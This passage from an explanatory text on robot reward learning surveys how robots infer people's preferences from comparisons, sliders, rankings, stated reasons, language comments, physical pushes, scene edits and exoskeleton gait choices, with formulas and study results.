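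Their criterion uses regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on the wrong weights. Let r(P, Q) be the fraction of the best possible reward that the robot loses if it follows the best path for weights w_P while the person's weights are really w_Q. The program picks the two weight vectors that maximise

belief in w_P × belief in w_Q × [r(P, Q) + r(Q, P)]

and shows the person the best path for each. It looks for two goals that are both plausible and that would be costly to confuse.

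The two rules lead to different questions in the coffee example after the person has picked A over B. Asking about A and B again scores higher on mutual information (0.20 bits, against 0.07 for A and C), but asking about A and C scores higher under the regret rule (0.11, against 0.09 for A and B). The robot now plans to follow A, and it would switch to C if the person picked C over A, which has a probability of 0.49. Repeating the first question could also change the plan, but only if the person now picks B, which has a probability of 0.31.

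The regret formula doesn't account for how reliably the person can answer. Someone with weights (1, 0) would pick A over C with probability only 0.62. Wilde and colleagues still expect the questions to be easy, because paths with high regret differ a lot in value. In their driving simulations, the user gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.94 when questions were chosen by regret, compared with 0.84 when they were chosen by mutual information.

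Two hundred simulated users answered 10 questions in each of three tasks. In the standard driving task, mutual information found more accurate weights than the regret rule, but both led to about equally good driving. The regret rule did better when there were more features. In a driving task with extra features such as acceleration, its average regret was close to zero after eight questions, while mutual information made little progress after the sixth. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the regret rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while mutual information still had an average regret of about 0.15 after eight questions.

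Researchers can measure success by the regret of the learned weights in the training situation or by the angle between the learned and true weights. In the standard driving task, regret in the training situation correlated at 0.92 with regret in new traffic situations, while the angle correlated at only 0.28. In the navigation task, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because each feature described one area of the map and a route through some areas gave no information about the others.

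The regret rule needs a planner to find the best path for each sampled weight vector in advance. Wilde and colleagues tested it only on simulated users, whose randomly drawn preferences included absurd ones such as driving across the road.

### Telling the person what to look at

All these rules assume that the person considers every feature, whereas the choice model in *Asking Smarter Questions* allows for inattention. People can also overlook features when they give demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife past a stove and a cat may steer around the stove but forget about the cat, and the robot may then infer that the cat doesn't matter. When DemPref starts from such a demonstration, it uses its first questions to correct the mistake.

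To avoid this, the program first sorts the features into three groups. Variation in the demonstrations indicates which features the person controlled carefully and which ones they neglected, and a language model votes on which features are irrelevant to the task. The program then edits the starting belief, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the weights:

- for carefully demonstrated features, it keeps what the demonstrations taught
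- for neglected features, it erases the estimate and starts from a flat belief
- for irrelevant features, it pulls the weights towards zero

The robot is now mostly uncertain about the neglected features, so choosing questions by mutual information leads it to ask about them. The robot can also tell the person what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask them to focus on that. It then ignores all other features when it interprets the answer.

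The researchers simulated a seven-joint arm in two tabletop scenes, with demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features. They scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination.

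The instructions to the person had mixed results in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance rose at first and then fell as the questions continued. Answers about the laptop alone show that the person wants distance from it, but not how much they would let the mug tilt to get it. The program also limits the length of the weight vector, so as the weight on laptop distance grew, the other weights shrank.

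Twelve people then tried the standard and edited beliefs, each with and without instructions. In each of the four conditions, they answered 10 questions in which the neglected feature was the laptop and 10 in which it was a bystander. Both changes improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Measured in standard deviations of the paired differences, the gain over the standard method was 1.4 for the edited belief alone, 1.6 for the instructions alone, and 5.8 for the two together.

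Instructions also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, participants didn't rank the versions with instructions significantly higher (p = 0.231). One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

The conditions of the study favoured the method. The demonstrations came from a simulated person, the program received the correct sorting of the features, and the researchers told participants what to want, as in the CRED study. The program also assumes that people follow the instruction. If someone still chooses the path with the steadier mug, the robot will attribute that choice to the distance from the laptop. In simulation, mistakes in the sorting reduced performance because the program then erased correct estimates.

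The researchers also ran the learned behaviour on a Franka arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, after doing all the learning in simulation. When the demonstrations had left out the cat, the standard method's best trajectories after 10 questions still brought the knife much closer to the cat than those from the edited belief. When they had left out the direction of the blade, every method did about equally well, including one that asked random questions, because the pool of trajectories held so many different blade angles that almost any comparison gave information about blade angle.

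## A drink-serving arm: answers by slider, ranking and language

A Fetch robot has to serve a customer milk, orange juice or water. It can carry the drink over a pan or behind it, high or low, fast or slowly. If the customer watches videos of two trajectories and picks one, that choice gives the robot at most one bit of information and doesn't show how strong the preference is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people use a slider instead to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory.

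### The slider

The slider runs from −1, a strong preference for trajectory B, to 1, a strong preference for trajectory A. A person who makes no mistakes puts it at

s = (R(A) − R(B)) / g

and at the nearest end if the formula gives a value beyond −1 or 1. Here g is the difference in reward at which the person pushes the slider all the way. Two people with the same taste can have different values of g, because one of them saves the ends for extreme cases. The program therefore has to estimate g as well as the weights.

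In the coffee example, path A has features (2, 0) and path B has features (0, 2), so R(A) − R(B) = 2w₁ − 2w₂. If the person picks A, the robot learns that w₁ is greater than w₂, which rules out half of the possible weights. If g is 2 and the person instead puts the slider at 0.5, then 2w₁ − 2w₂ = 1, so the weights must lie on the line w₁ − w₂ = 0.5. If the weights must also add up to 1, this one answer fixes them at (0.75, 0.25).

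With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space of weights. An answer at the end of the slider gives only an inequality, here w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, but that still leaves a smaller region than a choice does. Wilde and colleagues proved that, for the same questions and error-free answers, the worst-case error is never larger with slider answers than with choices.

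People place a slider less precisely than that, so the program assumes that they add a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to s before the slider rounds to the nearest 0.1. An answer of 0.5 then supports a band of weights around the line. In a pilot with three people, σ = 0.35 predicted the answers best, which is a large error on a slider two units long. Someone who means 0.5 would land on the wrong side of neutral about 6% of the time. If all positions are equally likely beforehand, a slider answer with this much noise gives roughly 0.9 bits about the position the person had in mind, compared with about 0.55 bits from its direction alone. The slider's 21 positions therefore add some information, but much less than they would if people placed it exactly.

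For the simulations, the researchers extended the driving simulator to ten features and created 284 simulated users, who each answered 20 questions. They compared the slider with a choice that included an "about equal" option. The table gives the alignment (the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights) and the fraction of the best possible reward that the learned driving earned.

| How the program chose questions | Alignment, choice | Alignment, slider | Reward, choice | Reward, slider |
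|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Random questions with a slider led to nearly the same alignment as carefully chosen questions without one. However, these simulated users had σ = 0.1, less than a third of the error in the pilot. With σ = 0.3, every method learned less well, though the slider kept an advantage on both measures.

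In two online studies of the drink-serving task, 18 and 14 people watched videos of the Fetch. After ten questions in each format, the rewards learned from the slider better predicted their answers to ten more questions (p < 0.001). Participants also gave those answers by slider, which could have favoured the slider, but Wilde and colleagues argue from a reanalysis with mixed answers that this doesn't explain the result.

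Despite the slider's better predictions, participants' ratings of the best trajectory under each learned reward didn't differ significantly between the two formats. The task may have been too simple to reveal a difference, since choices already earned 97% of the possible reward in the driving simulation. Participants found choices slightly easier (p < 0.01) and didn't rate the slider as significantly more expressive, although it was introduced for that purpose.

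### Rankings from more than one person

A robot in a shared home may receive answers from several people without knowing who gave each one. In an experiment in Bıyık's thesis, a Fetch robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is so full that something may fall off. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but usually holds toys. People disagree about the best place, so a single reward function fitted to all their answers may suit none of them.

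Bıyık, citing theoretical work by Zhao and colleagues, explains that comparing two trajectories at a time can't always reveal that there are several reward functions. Suppose one person prefers the shelves in the order top, middle, bottom, a second person prefers the reverse, and each gives half of the answers. For every pair of shelves, the answers split evenly. They would also split evenly in a household where one person's order is middle, top, bottom and the other's is the reverse, so the robot can't tell the two households apart from pairwise answers, however many it gets. Full rankings would distinguish them, because the middle shelf always comes second in the first household and the top shelf always comes second in the other.

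The program treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all the trajectories according to the softmax model, then the best of those that remain, and so on, which is known as the Plackett–Luce model. If a fraction pₘ of the answers comes from reward function Rₘ, the probability of ranking K trajectories in the order ξ₁, …, ξ_K is

P(ranking) = Σₘ pₘ Πⱼ [ exp Rₘ(ξⱼ) / (exp Rₘ(ξⱼ) + … + exp Rₘ(ξ_K)) ]

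The program then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the weights in each reward function and about the fractions pₘ. The engineer chooses the number of reward functions, M, in advance. With unlimited rankings of K trajectories, the program can recover all M functions if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down. Rankings of six trajectories are therefore enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight are enough for six. Shorter rankings can still distinguish some mixtures, such as the two households.

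In a simulation with 100 pairs of users, a program that assumed two reward functions came closer to the true weights over 15 rankings of six trajectories. For a program that assumed one reward function, the median error hardly changed and the average error grew.

For the shelf experiment, 26 people in 13 pairs ranked videos drawn from 351 recorded trajectories. Each pair ranked 15 sets of videos chosen by mutual information, 15 chosen at random and 10 used for testing. The researchers decided at random which of the two people answered each time, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Mutual information led to faster learning (p < 0.05), but by the end both methods predicted the test rankings about equally well, and using mutual information reduced the data needed by only about 10%. Bıyık attributes this to the simplicity of the task, in which the trajectories differed in few ways. The reduction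 was about 35% in a second study, where 24 people ranked Lunar Lander trajectories after instructions either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible.

Both studies measured how well the program predicted further rankings, not how satisfied people were with the robot. A robot that has learned what both people want must still decide whose preference to follow when it puts the banana away.

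### Asking for the reason

A robot can also ask people why they prefer a trajectory. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had a program ask two questions about each pair of trajectories in a driving simulator: which one the person preferred, and which feature was most responsible for that preference. They assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

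P(feature i) ∝ exp(β |wᵢ (Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B))|)

If the person in the coffee example picks A over B and β is 1, the belief in the three candidate weights becomes 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33. If the person also says the level cup was the reason, it becomes 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24. In this example, the reason changes the belief as much as a second, independent choice of A would.

People's choices also became more consistent when the program asked for reasons. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated a rationality coefficient of 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. When two trajectories differ in reward by 0.5, this increase raises the probability of picking the better one from 0.69 to 0.94. But when the program asked about features, it also favoured pairs of trajectories that differed in only a few of them, so some of the improvement may come from easier comparisons.

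Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question helped in simulation. For one set of true weights, it raised the probability that the program assigned to those weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. When the program also accounted for that possible answer in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their method for choosing questions, interacts badly with the extra answer.

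They then asked ten students 20 questions of each type. In new traffic situations, the students chose the driving learned from comparisons with reasons 74% of the time. They rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and said they would answer them despite the extra work. The study gave both methods the same number of questions, not the same amount of time, so it doesn't show that asking for reasons teaches the robot more per minute. Asking for reasons also requires features that an ordinary user can understand.

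### "Move farther from the stove"

Feature questions let people give only the reasons an engineer has listed. With comparative language feedback, people watch a single trajectory and say in their own words how to improve it. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) turned these comments into directions in a space of trajectories.

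They first trained two neural networks. One converts a trajectory into a vector z, and the other, a pretrained language model, converts a phrase into a vector v. Each training example consists of two trajectories and a phrase describing how B differs from A, such as "move farther from the stove". Training minimises

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−v · (z_B − z_A))) ]

which is small when v points in the same direction as the step from A to B. The phrase describes the difference and doesn't say which trajectory is better, so the same data can serve users with opposite tastes. On new trajectories and phrases in two simulated arm tasks, v pointed the right way in 84.9% and 82.9% of cases.

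When a user watches a trajectory and asks for a change, the program adds the two vectors. The result, z + v, represents an imaginary trajectory that is farther from the stove but otherwise similar. The program then trains a third network to predict rewards, using two kinds of comparison under the Bradley–Terry model:

- the user prefers z + v to z, because they asked for the change
- the user prefers z + v to z + v′, where v′ stands for another phrase they could have used

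The second comparison assumes that people ask for the change that matters most to them, so a user who mentions the stove presumably cares less about speed. In simulation, the two comparisons worked better together than either did alone. The reward has to be more flexible than a weighted sum of the coordinates of z, because adding v to a weighted sum would always change the reward by the same amount. Moving farther from the stove would then always be an improvement, however far away the arm already was.

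Ten people tried the method on a WidowX arm that had to take a spoon from a wall above a stove without passing over a pan. They gave 20 typed comments and 20 pairwise choices, and half the people started with each method. Across the survey, they rated the language method 23.9% higher on average than pairwise choices, and they also rated the behaviour it produced higher over the whole course of learning (p < 0.05). However, ratings fell between the fifth and tenth comments. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because the sample was small or because people were more lenient at first.

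Each comment, including typing, took 11.3% less time than a choice. People watched one trajectory for a comment and two for a choice, so thinking and typing probably used up much of the time they saved on watching. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, and one was satisfied with that of choices. However, eight found choices convenient, while six found language convenient.

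The researchers also had to collect 321 trajectories and 496 sentences for this one kitchen before anyone could use the method, and the program can't reliably interpret comments about objects missing from that data. The program also chose at random which trajectories to show. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to active learning. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) instead used a large language model to represent the belief over preference functions, so that the robot can learn from both comments and rankings.

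### Information and effort

The number of possible answers sets an upper limit on how much one answer can tell the robot.

| Format | Trajectories to watch | Possible answers | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Choice with "about equal" | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Choice plus one of seven features | 2 | 14 | 3.8 |
| Slider in steps of 0.1 | 2 | 21 | 4.4 |
| Ranking of six | 6 | 720 | 9.5 |

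A ranking has by far the highest limit, but the person has to watch three times as many trajectories as for a slider answer. Per trajectory watched, the limit is 1.6 bits for the ranking and 2.2 for the slider. Each pair of people in the shelf experiment ranked 240 videos in total, counting repeats, and Bıyık left volume removal out of the study to shorten the sessions. Rankings are therefore easiest to justify when the robot has to separate several people's preferences, which pairwise choices may be unable to do, however many people answer. For a single user, a slider or feature question needs no more viewing than a pairwise choice. Free-form comments have no fixed list of answers and so no comparable limit, but the robot can use only the distinctions its trained networks have learned.

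## A cup-carrying arm: learning from a person's push

In all of these formats, the person watches the robot first and answers afterwards. A person sitting next to a robot arm can also push it while it is moving. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) asked what the arm should do once that person lets go. A later journal article by Losey and colleagues combines this paper with a 2018 follow-up and includes two user studies on a Kinova JACO2, a seven-joint arm.

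### Yielding and returning to the plan

Under impedance control, the damped-spring scheme that returns an arm to its planned path after a push, the motors apply the torque

u = K(q_r − q) + B(q̇_r − q̇)

where q is the position of the joints, q_r is the planned position at that moment, and the dots mark speeds. The first term is the spring and the second is the damping. The engineer chooses the stiffness K and the damping B. A lower stiffness makes the arm easier to push aside.

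If the arm has a vertical stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a person who wants a coffee mug 10 centimetres lower has to press down with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, for as long as they want it there.

Some robots instead stop on contact, go slack or change the timing of their motion, but they also resume their original plan afterwards. That plan was best under the robot's original reward function, so a robot that resumes it treats the reward function as correct and the push as a disturbance.

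Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about the weights, because pushing takes effort and a person who pushes probably thinks the plan is wrong. They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for acting when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's weights. Solving such a problem exactly takes far too long for an arm that has to respond within milliseconds or seconds, so they simplify it.

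The robot keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability distribution over their possible values, so it has no measure of its uncertainty. It also plans as if it were about to learn the true weights. As a result, it never moves just to find out whether the person will object, whereas the programs in the earlier sections choose their questions for what the answers will reveal.

### From a force to new weights

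The robot first converts the push into a path that the person might have wanted:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U

Here ξ_r is the planned path and U is a list with one entry for each time step, all zero except at the moment of the push. The number μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A sets its shape. If A were the identity matrix, only the point that the person touched would move, leaving a spike in the path. Losey and colleagues use a matrix that ties each point to its neighbours and keeps the two ends fixed. On a path with three points between start and goal, a push that lowers the middle point by 10 centimetres also lowers the other two by 5 centimetres. The person never indicated how far along the path the change should extend, so this part of the "intended" path reflects the engineer's choice of A. The 2017 paper used a different matrix, based on acceleration instead of velocity.

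Next, the robot compares the features of the two paths and shifts the weights by the difference:

new w = old w + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up.

This rule comes from an exponential model like the one for comparisons. The robot assumes that people tend to indicate paths that have a high reward and stay near the current plan. After an approximation that avoids summing over every path the person could have indicated, the log-probability of the push is w · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] plus a term that doesn't depend on w. The starting belief is a bell curve around the initial weights with variance α. The most probable weights then maximise

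w · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖w − w₀‖² / 2α

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The learning rate α therefore also measures how much the engineer doubts the initial weights.

Finally, the robot plans the best path for the new weights and follows it under impedance control. It replans from the start of the task. If it planned from wherever the person was holding the arm, the planned and actual positions would always coincide and the spring would exert no force. People need that resistance to feel where the robot plans to move and whether they should keep pushing.

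The robot repeats this procedure at every time step, so a long push counts as many corrections. The formula doesn't limit how large the weights can grow, but in practice they stop changing when the person is satisfied with the robot's path and lets go.

### One push, two features

Suppose the robot gives uprightness a weight of 0.5 and closeness to the table a weight of 0. The person pushes the cup down, which raises closeness by 0.3 but also tilts the cup, lowering uprightness by 0.1. With α = 1, the update gives the weights in the third row of the table.

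| | Uprightness | Closeness to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the push | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in the features | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Weights after updating all at once | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weights after updating one at a time | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the alternative that Losey and colleagues propose to prevent unintended learning. They assume that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, so the robot updates only the feature that changed most.

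Even this small difference can change the plan. For example, the robot might have to choose between a level path with features (1.0, 0.5) and a lower, slightly tilted path with features (0.8, 0.8). It scores the tilted path higher, 0.56 to 0.55, after updating both weights at once, but scores the level path higher, 0.65 to 0.64, after updating one at a time.

Picking the largest change is a shortcut for a slower calculation, in which the robot works out how changing each weight alone would alter its best path, then picks the weight whose effect best matches the push. That calculation takes too long during a task, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes the feature it applies to. They also scale the features to be equally sensitive, because otherwise the largest change might only reflect the choice of units.

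The shortcut fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push lowers the cup by 0.1 and tilts it by 0.3, the robot cuts the weight on uprightness to 0.2 and learns nothing about height.

Losey and colleagues first simulated a robot that moves as a point in a plane. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both updates worked equally well. When the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by mistake, they had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps with the all-at-once update and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time update. In another simulation, the robot learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections. A version that kept each deformed path but learned no weights needed more corrections and more effort, because each push changed only part of the path.

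### Two studies with the Kinova arm

The first study compared an arm that learned from people's pushes with one that used only impedance control. Ten people corrected an arm that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. They attempted each task twice with each method. The researchers showed them the robot's initial path and the desired one, and asked them to achieve the desired path with as little pushing as possible.

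When the robot learned, participants pushed with less force and for less time, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a 7-point scale, participants' rating of how well the robot understood what they wanted rose from 1.70 to 5.10, and their rating of how well it collaborated rose from 1.80 to 4.80.

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.70, not significantly different from 4.90 for impedance control. One said that after a hard enough push, the robot "would seem to fall into another mode". Under impedance control, the arm always reacts like a spring. The learning robot may change its whole route when it replans, and the person can't see the new route in advance.

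Learning was fairly easy because each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature. The study also didn't include a robot that kept the deformed path without learning a reward, so we can't tell how much of the benefit on the real arm came from learning the reward.

In the second study, 12 people compared the two updates. In one task, only the cup's height was wrong. In the other, both its height and its angle were wrong.

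| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Cup angle under the final weights | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Cup height under the final weights | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
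| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time update protected the correct angle but made the height harder to teach. Losey and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because the robot ignored the change in height whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

The two methods also didn't differ significantly overall in the quality of the robot's motion during the task. Updating one feature at a time mainly improved what the robot had learned by the end. Participants felt that this method updated the right things (p = 0.031) and needed less undoing (p < 0.01), but they didn't feel significantly more successful. The researchers had told them how each method learned, which could have influenced both their ratings and how they pushed.

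Nearly all the participants in the two studies had technical backgrounds, and the robot had at most three features, all easy to understand. With 20 features, one push would change many of them at once, and picking the largest change would be much less reliable.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person who drags an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion hasn't changed, only the moved object can explain the correction.

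Their method, FERRET, learns a new feature from a series of such edits or from ordinary movements of the arm. The person starts with a bad arrangement, such as an arm directly above the laptop, and gradually changes it into a good one. A neural network then uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn to give later arrangements lower costs than earlier ones. One version describes each object by its type, properties and position relative to the gripper. In this version, moving the laptop left is the same as moving the gripper right, so it can learn from both. Another version represents the scene as a network of objects and learns which relations between them matter.

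Ngui and colleagues placed a laptop, which the robot needed to avoid, next to a cup, which it didn't. When they moved the arm away from both, none of the models learned which object to avoid. When they moved only the laptop, the version with relative positions learned a feature close to the true one. The network versions marked too wide an area as one to be avoided, and an earlier method that receives only the objects' coordinates never linked the feature to the laptop.

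In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The network versions did well, with almost no error for closed cups. However, the researchers taught this condition by moving the arm while it carried open and closed cups, so the success came from giving the program the cups' properties, not from rearranging the scene.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. People may not find it natural to rearrange a table to suit a robot's mistake. They also can't move a stove or a wall, except in the virtual scenes the researchers use to collect corrections. FERRET learns what to avoid, but not yet how much avoiding it matters compared with, say, keeping the path short. The researchers suggest that people could show this by stopping an edit as soon as the motion becomes acceptable.

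### Pushes that belong together

The update rule treats each push as independent, given the weights. That assumption fails when a person can't fix everything at once. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two Franka arms carried a bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table, and a person could push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side stretched or squeezed the bag, and pushing the second arm restored its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone will infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

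Li and colleagues instead score the whole series of K pushes:

D = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

The first sum adds up the rewards of the paths after each push, counting earlier ones less (this α lies between 0 and 1 and isn't the learning rate). The second sum subtracts the effort of the pushes aₜ. The program then compares D with the highest value a person with the same weights could have achieved in K pushes. If the person didn't care about the bag, some of the effort in the second push was wasted, and a better series of pushes was available. If they did care, the two pushes come close to the best they could have done, so it is more probable that they cared.

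Finding the best series of pushes is slow because the program has to search over both when and how to push. It does this in advance for each candidate set of weights, so during the task it only has to score the pushes the person makes.

Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the program had to identify the right reward among three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of cases when it considered the whole series of pushes, but in only 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated the pushes as independent. When it learned only from the final path, it succeeded in 53%, and the robot had to wait until the person finished.

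Li and colleagues chose a task that no single push could fix. In a simulated navigation task with 15 online participants, the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections when there was one robot to correct. With two robots, learning from the final path alone was much less accurate. The program also had very few possible preferences to consider. With continuous weights, as on the Kinova arm, it couldn't work out the best series of corrections for every possible preference in advance.

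### When people step in

Learning from a push also assumes that the person has a good reason for it. An accidental bump would change the weights just as a deliberate push does, and people sometimes correct a robot that is doing fine. A person may also push for a reason that no known feature captures, a problem that *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses.

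In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used data from an experiment in which 120 people supervised a Kinova Gen3 arm as it put blocks into holes of matching shapes and colours. They had found in an earlier analysis that people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. They then trained a neural network to predict when someone would intervene, using seven measures of the robot's motion, including how directly it moved towards the goal, how steady its direction was and how clearly its motion revealed where it was going. This network predicted interventions better than one that used only the efficiency of the path, which represents the usual assumption that people react to a loss of reward.

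If the timing of a push depends on the goal, the robot can also infer the goal from the timing. Suppose the arm is moving directly towards the blue hole. A person who wants the block in the blue hole has little reason to intervene, so an early push makes the red hole more likely. The program calculates how probable the observed timing would be for each possible goal. It combines this with a second estimate, based on where the person first grasped the gripper and how they started to move it:

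P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(grasp and first movement | goal)^0.2

For pushes in the first 90% of the robot's motion, the combined estimate was more accurate than either estimate alone. When Wang and colleagues included later pushes, the combined estimate became less accurate than the one from the grasp and first movement. Late in the motion, the gripper is usually close to the right hole, so its position already indicates the goal. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. Timing is therefore useful mainly when the robot has to react before the person finishes an early correction, but many participants waited until the robot had almost finished moving.

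The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following preset paths. People who saw a robot improve might step in at different moments.

### Comparisons before and after the push

A correction can also provide comparisons like those in the earlier sections, without anyone asking a question. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from the same experiment, all from the first 90% of the planned motion. The path the person guided the arm along is presumably better than the one the robot would have followed. The motion before the push may provide comparisons too. If people step in once a robot's behaviour has become bad enough, each moment before the push should be slightly better than the next.

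Wang and Fitzgerald turned both ideas into pairs of options and trained neural networks to give the better option in each pair a higher value. For the path after the push, they compared the two paths as wholes in one version and at 30 matching points in another. For the motion before the push, they assumed in one version that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse, and in another that it improved up to some moment and then got worse.

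The researchers could not check the learned values directly, so they tested whether they could use them to identify the right hole and predict how soon the person would step in. The table gives average errors from the runs used to choose the model settings. The first error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and target distributions over goals, which is zero when they match.

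| Comparisons used for training | Error in the goal | Error in the time of the push (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After the push, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| After the push, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Before the push, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Before the push, rise and then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 |

Comparing the paths point by point worked best for finding the goal, while assuming a steady decline worked best for predicting the push. Wang and Fitzgerald then combined these two versions by training a separate network on each. The combination did well on both tests, though not significantly better than the best single version on either. It beat an adapted version of MILE, an earlier method that also learns from when and how people intervene (p < 0.001 on both tests).

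The combination worked about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't trained on. But all participants had the same task of putting blocks into matching holes, so the experiment shows that people correct such mistakes in similar ways and doesn't test whether the method can learn one person's taste. The program also used the true goals during training, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have. And the researchers didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so we don't yet know whether doing so would reduce how often people have to push.

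## Exoskeletons: comparing gaits while wearing the robot

A lower-body exoskeleton moves its wearer's legs, so the wearer has to walk in a gait before a program can ask about it. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) did this with the Atalante, an exoskeleton that Wandercraft developed for people with limited mobility. Calculating a stable gait takes a long time, so engineers calculate many in advance, varying features such as step length and step duration, and store them in a library. The program has to find the gait in the library that the wearer likes best.

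All the wearers in the experiments below were able-bodied. The results therefore don't show how well these methods work for patients.

### Comfort and energy use

Some researchers tune an exoskeleton to reduce the energy its wearer uses, which they estimate from the wearer's breathing. This measure is a poor guide on the Atalante, because its motors do the walking without effort from the wearer. Tucker and colleagues recorded wearers' energy use anyway and found that it didn't indicate which gaits people preferred. Engineers often design robot gaits to minimise the energy the machine needs to cover a given distance, but Tucker and colleagues point out that how this relates to wearers' preferences is poorly understood.

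Energy use is more meaningful for lighter exoskeletons, which only assist the wearer's muscles, but it is slow to measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, averaged it over the last three minutes of a five-minute walk, while a comparison can take less than a minute. They also argue that no single physiological measure can capture the wearer's experience, which depends on comfort, balance, fatigue and exertion.

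Tucker and colleagues ask wearers to compare gaits rather than score them, citing studies of web search and autonomous driving in which people's comparisons were more reliable than their scores.

### Preferring something in the middle

Suppose a wearer likes steps of medium length. If the reward is a weight multiplied by step length, it either rises or falls steadily as steps get longer, so the longest or shortest step scores highest, never a medium one. An engineer could add a feature for the distance from the ideal step length, but the program's task is to find that length.

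A Gaussian process avoids this problem because it doesn't fix the shape of the function in advance. CRED used one to predict which environments would be informative, whereas here the unknown function is the reward itself. The engineer specifies only how smooth the reward is likely to be, usually with a formula for how strongly the rewards of two gaits correlate:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

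Here x and x′ are the two step lengths, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls as the difference between them grows. The first Atalante experiment used ℓ = 3 centimetres, so the rewards of two gaits have a correlation of 0.95 if their step lengths differ by 1 centimetre, 0.25 if they differ by 5, and almost zero if they differ by 10.

The choice model is nearly the same as softmax. The program assumes that the person judges each gait with a random Gaussian error of standard deviation τ and picks the one that seems better:

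P(A over B) = F((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 τ))

where F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's reward is higher by τ, the person picks A 76% of the time.

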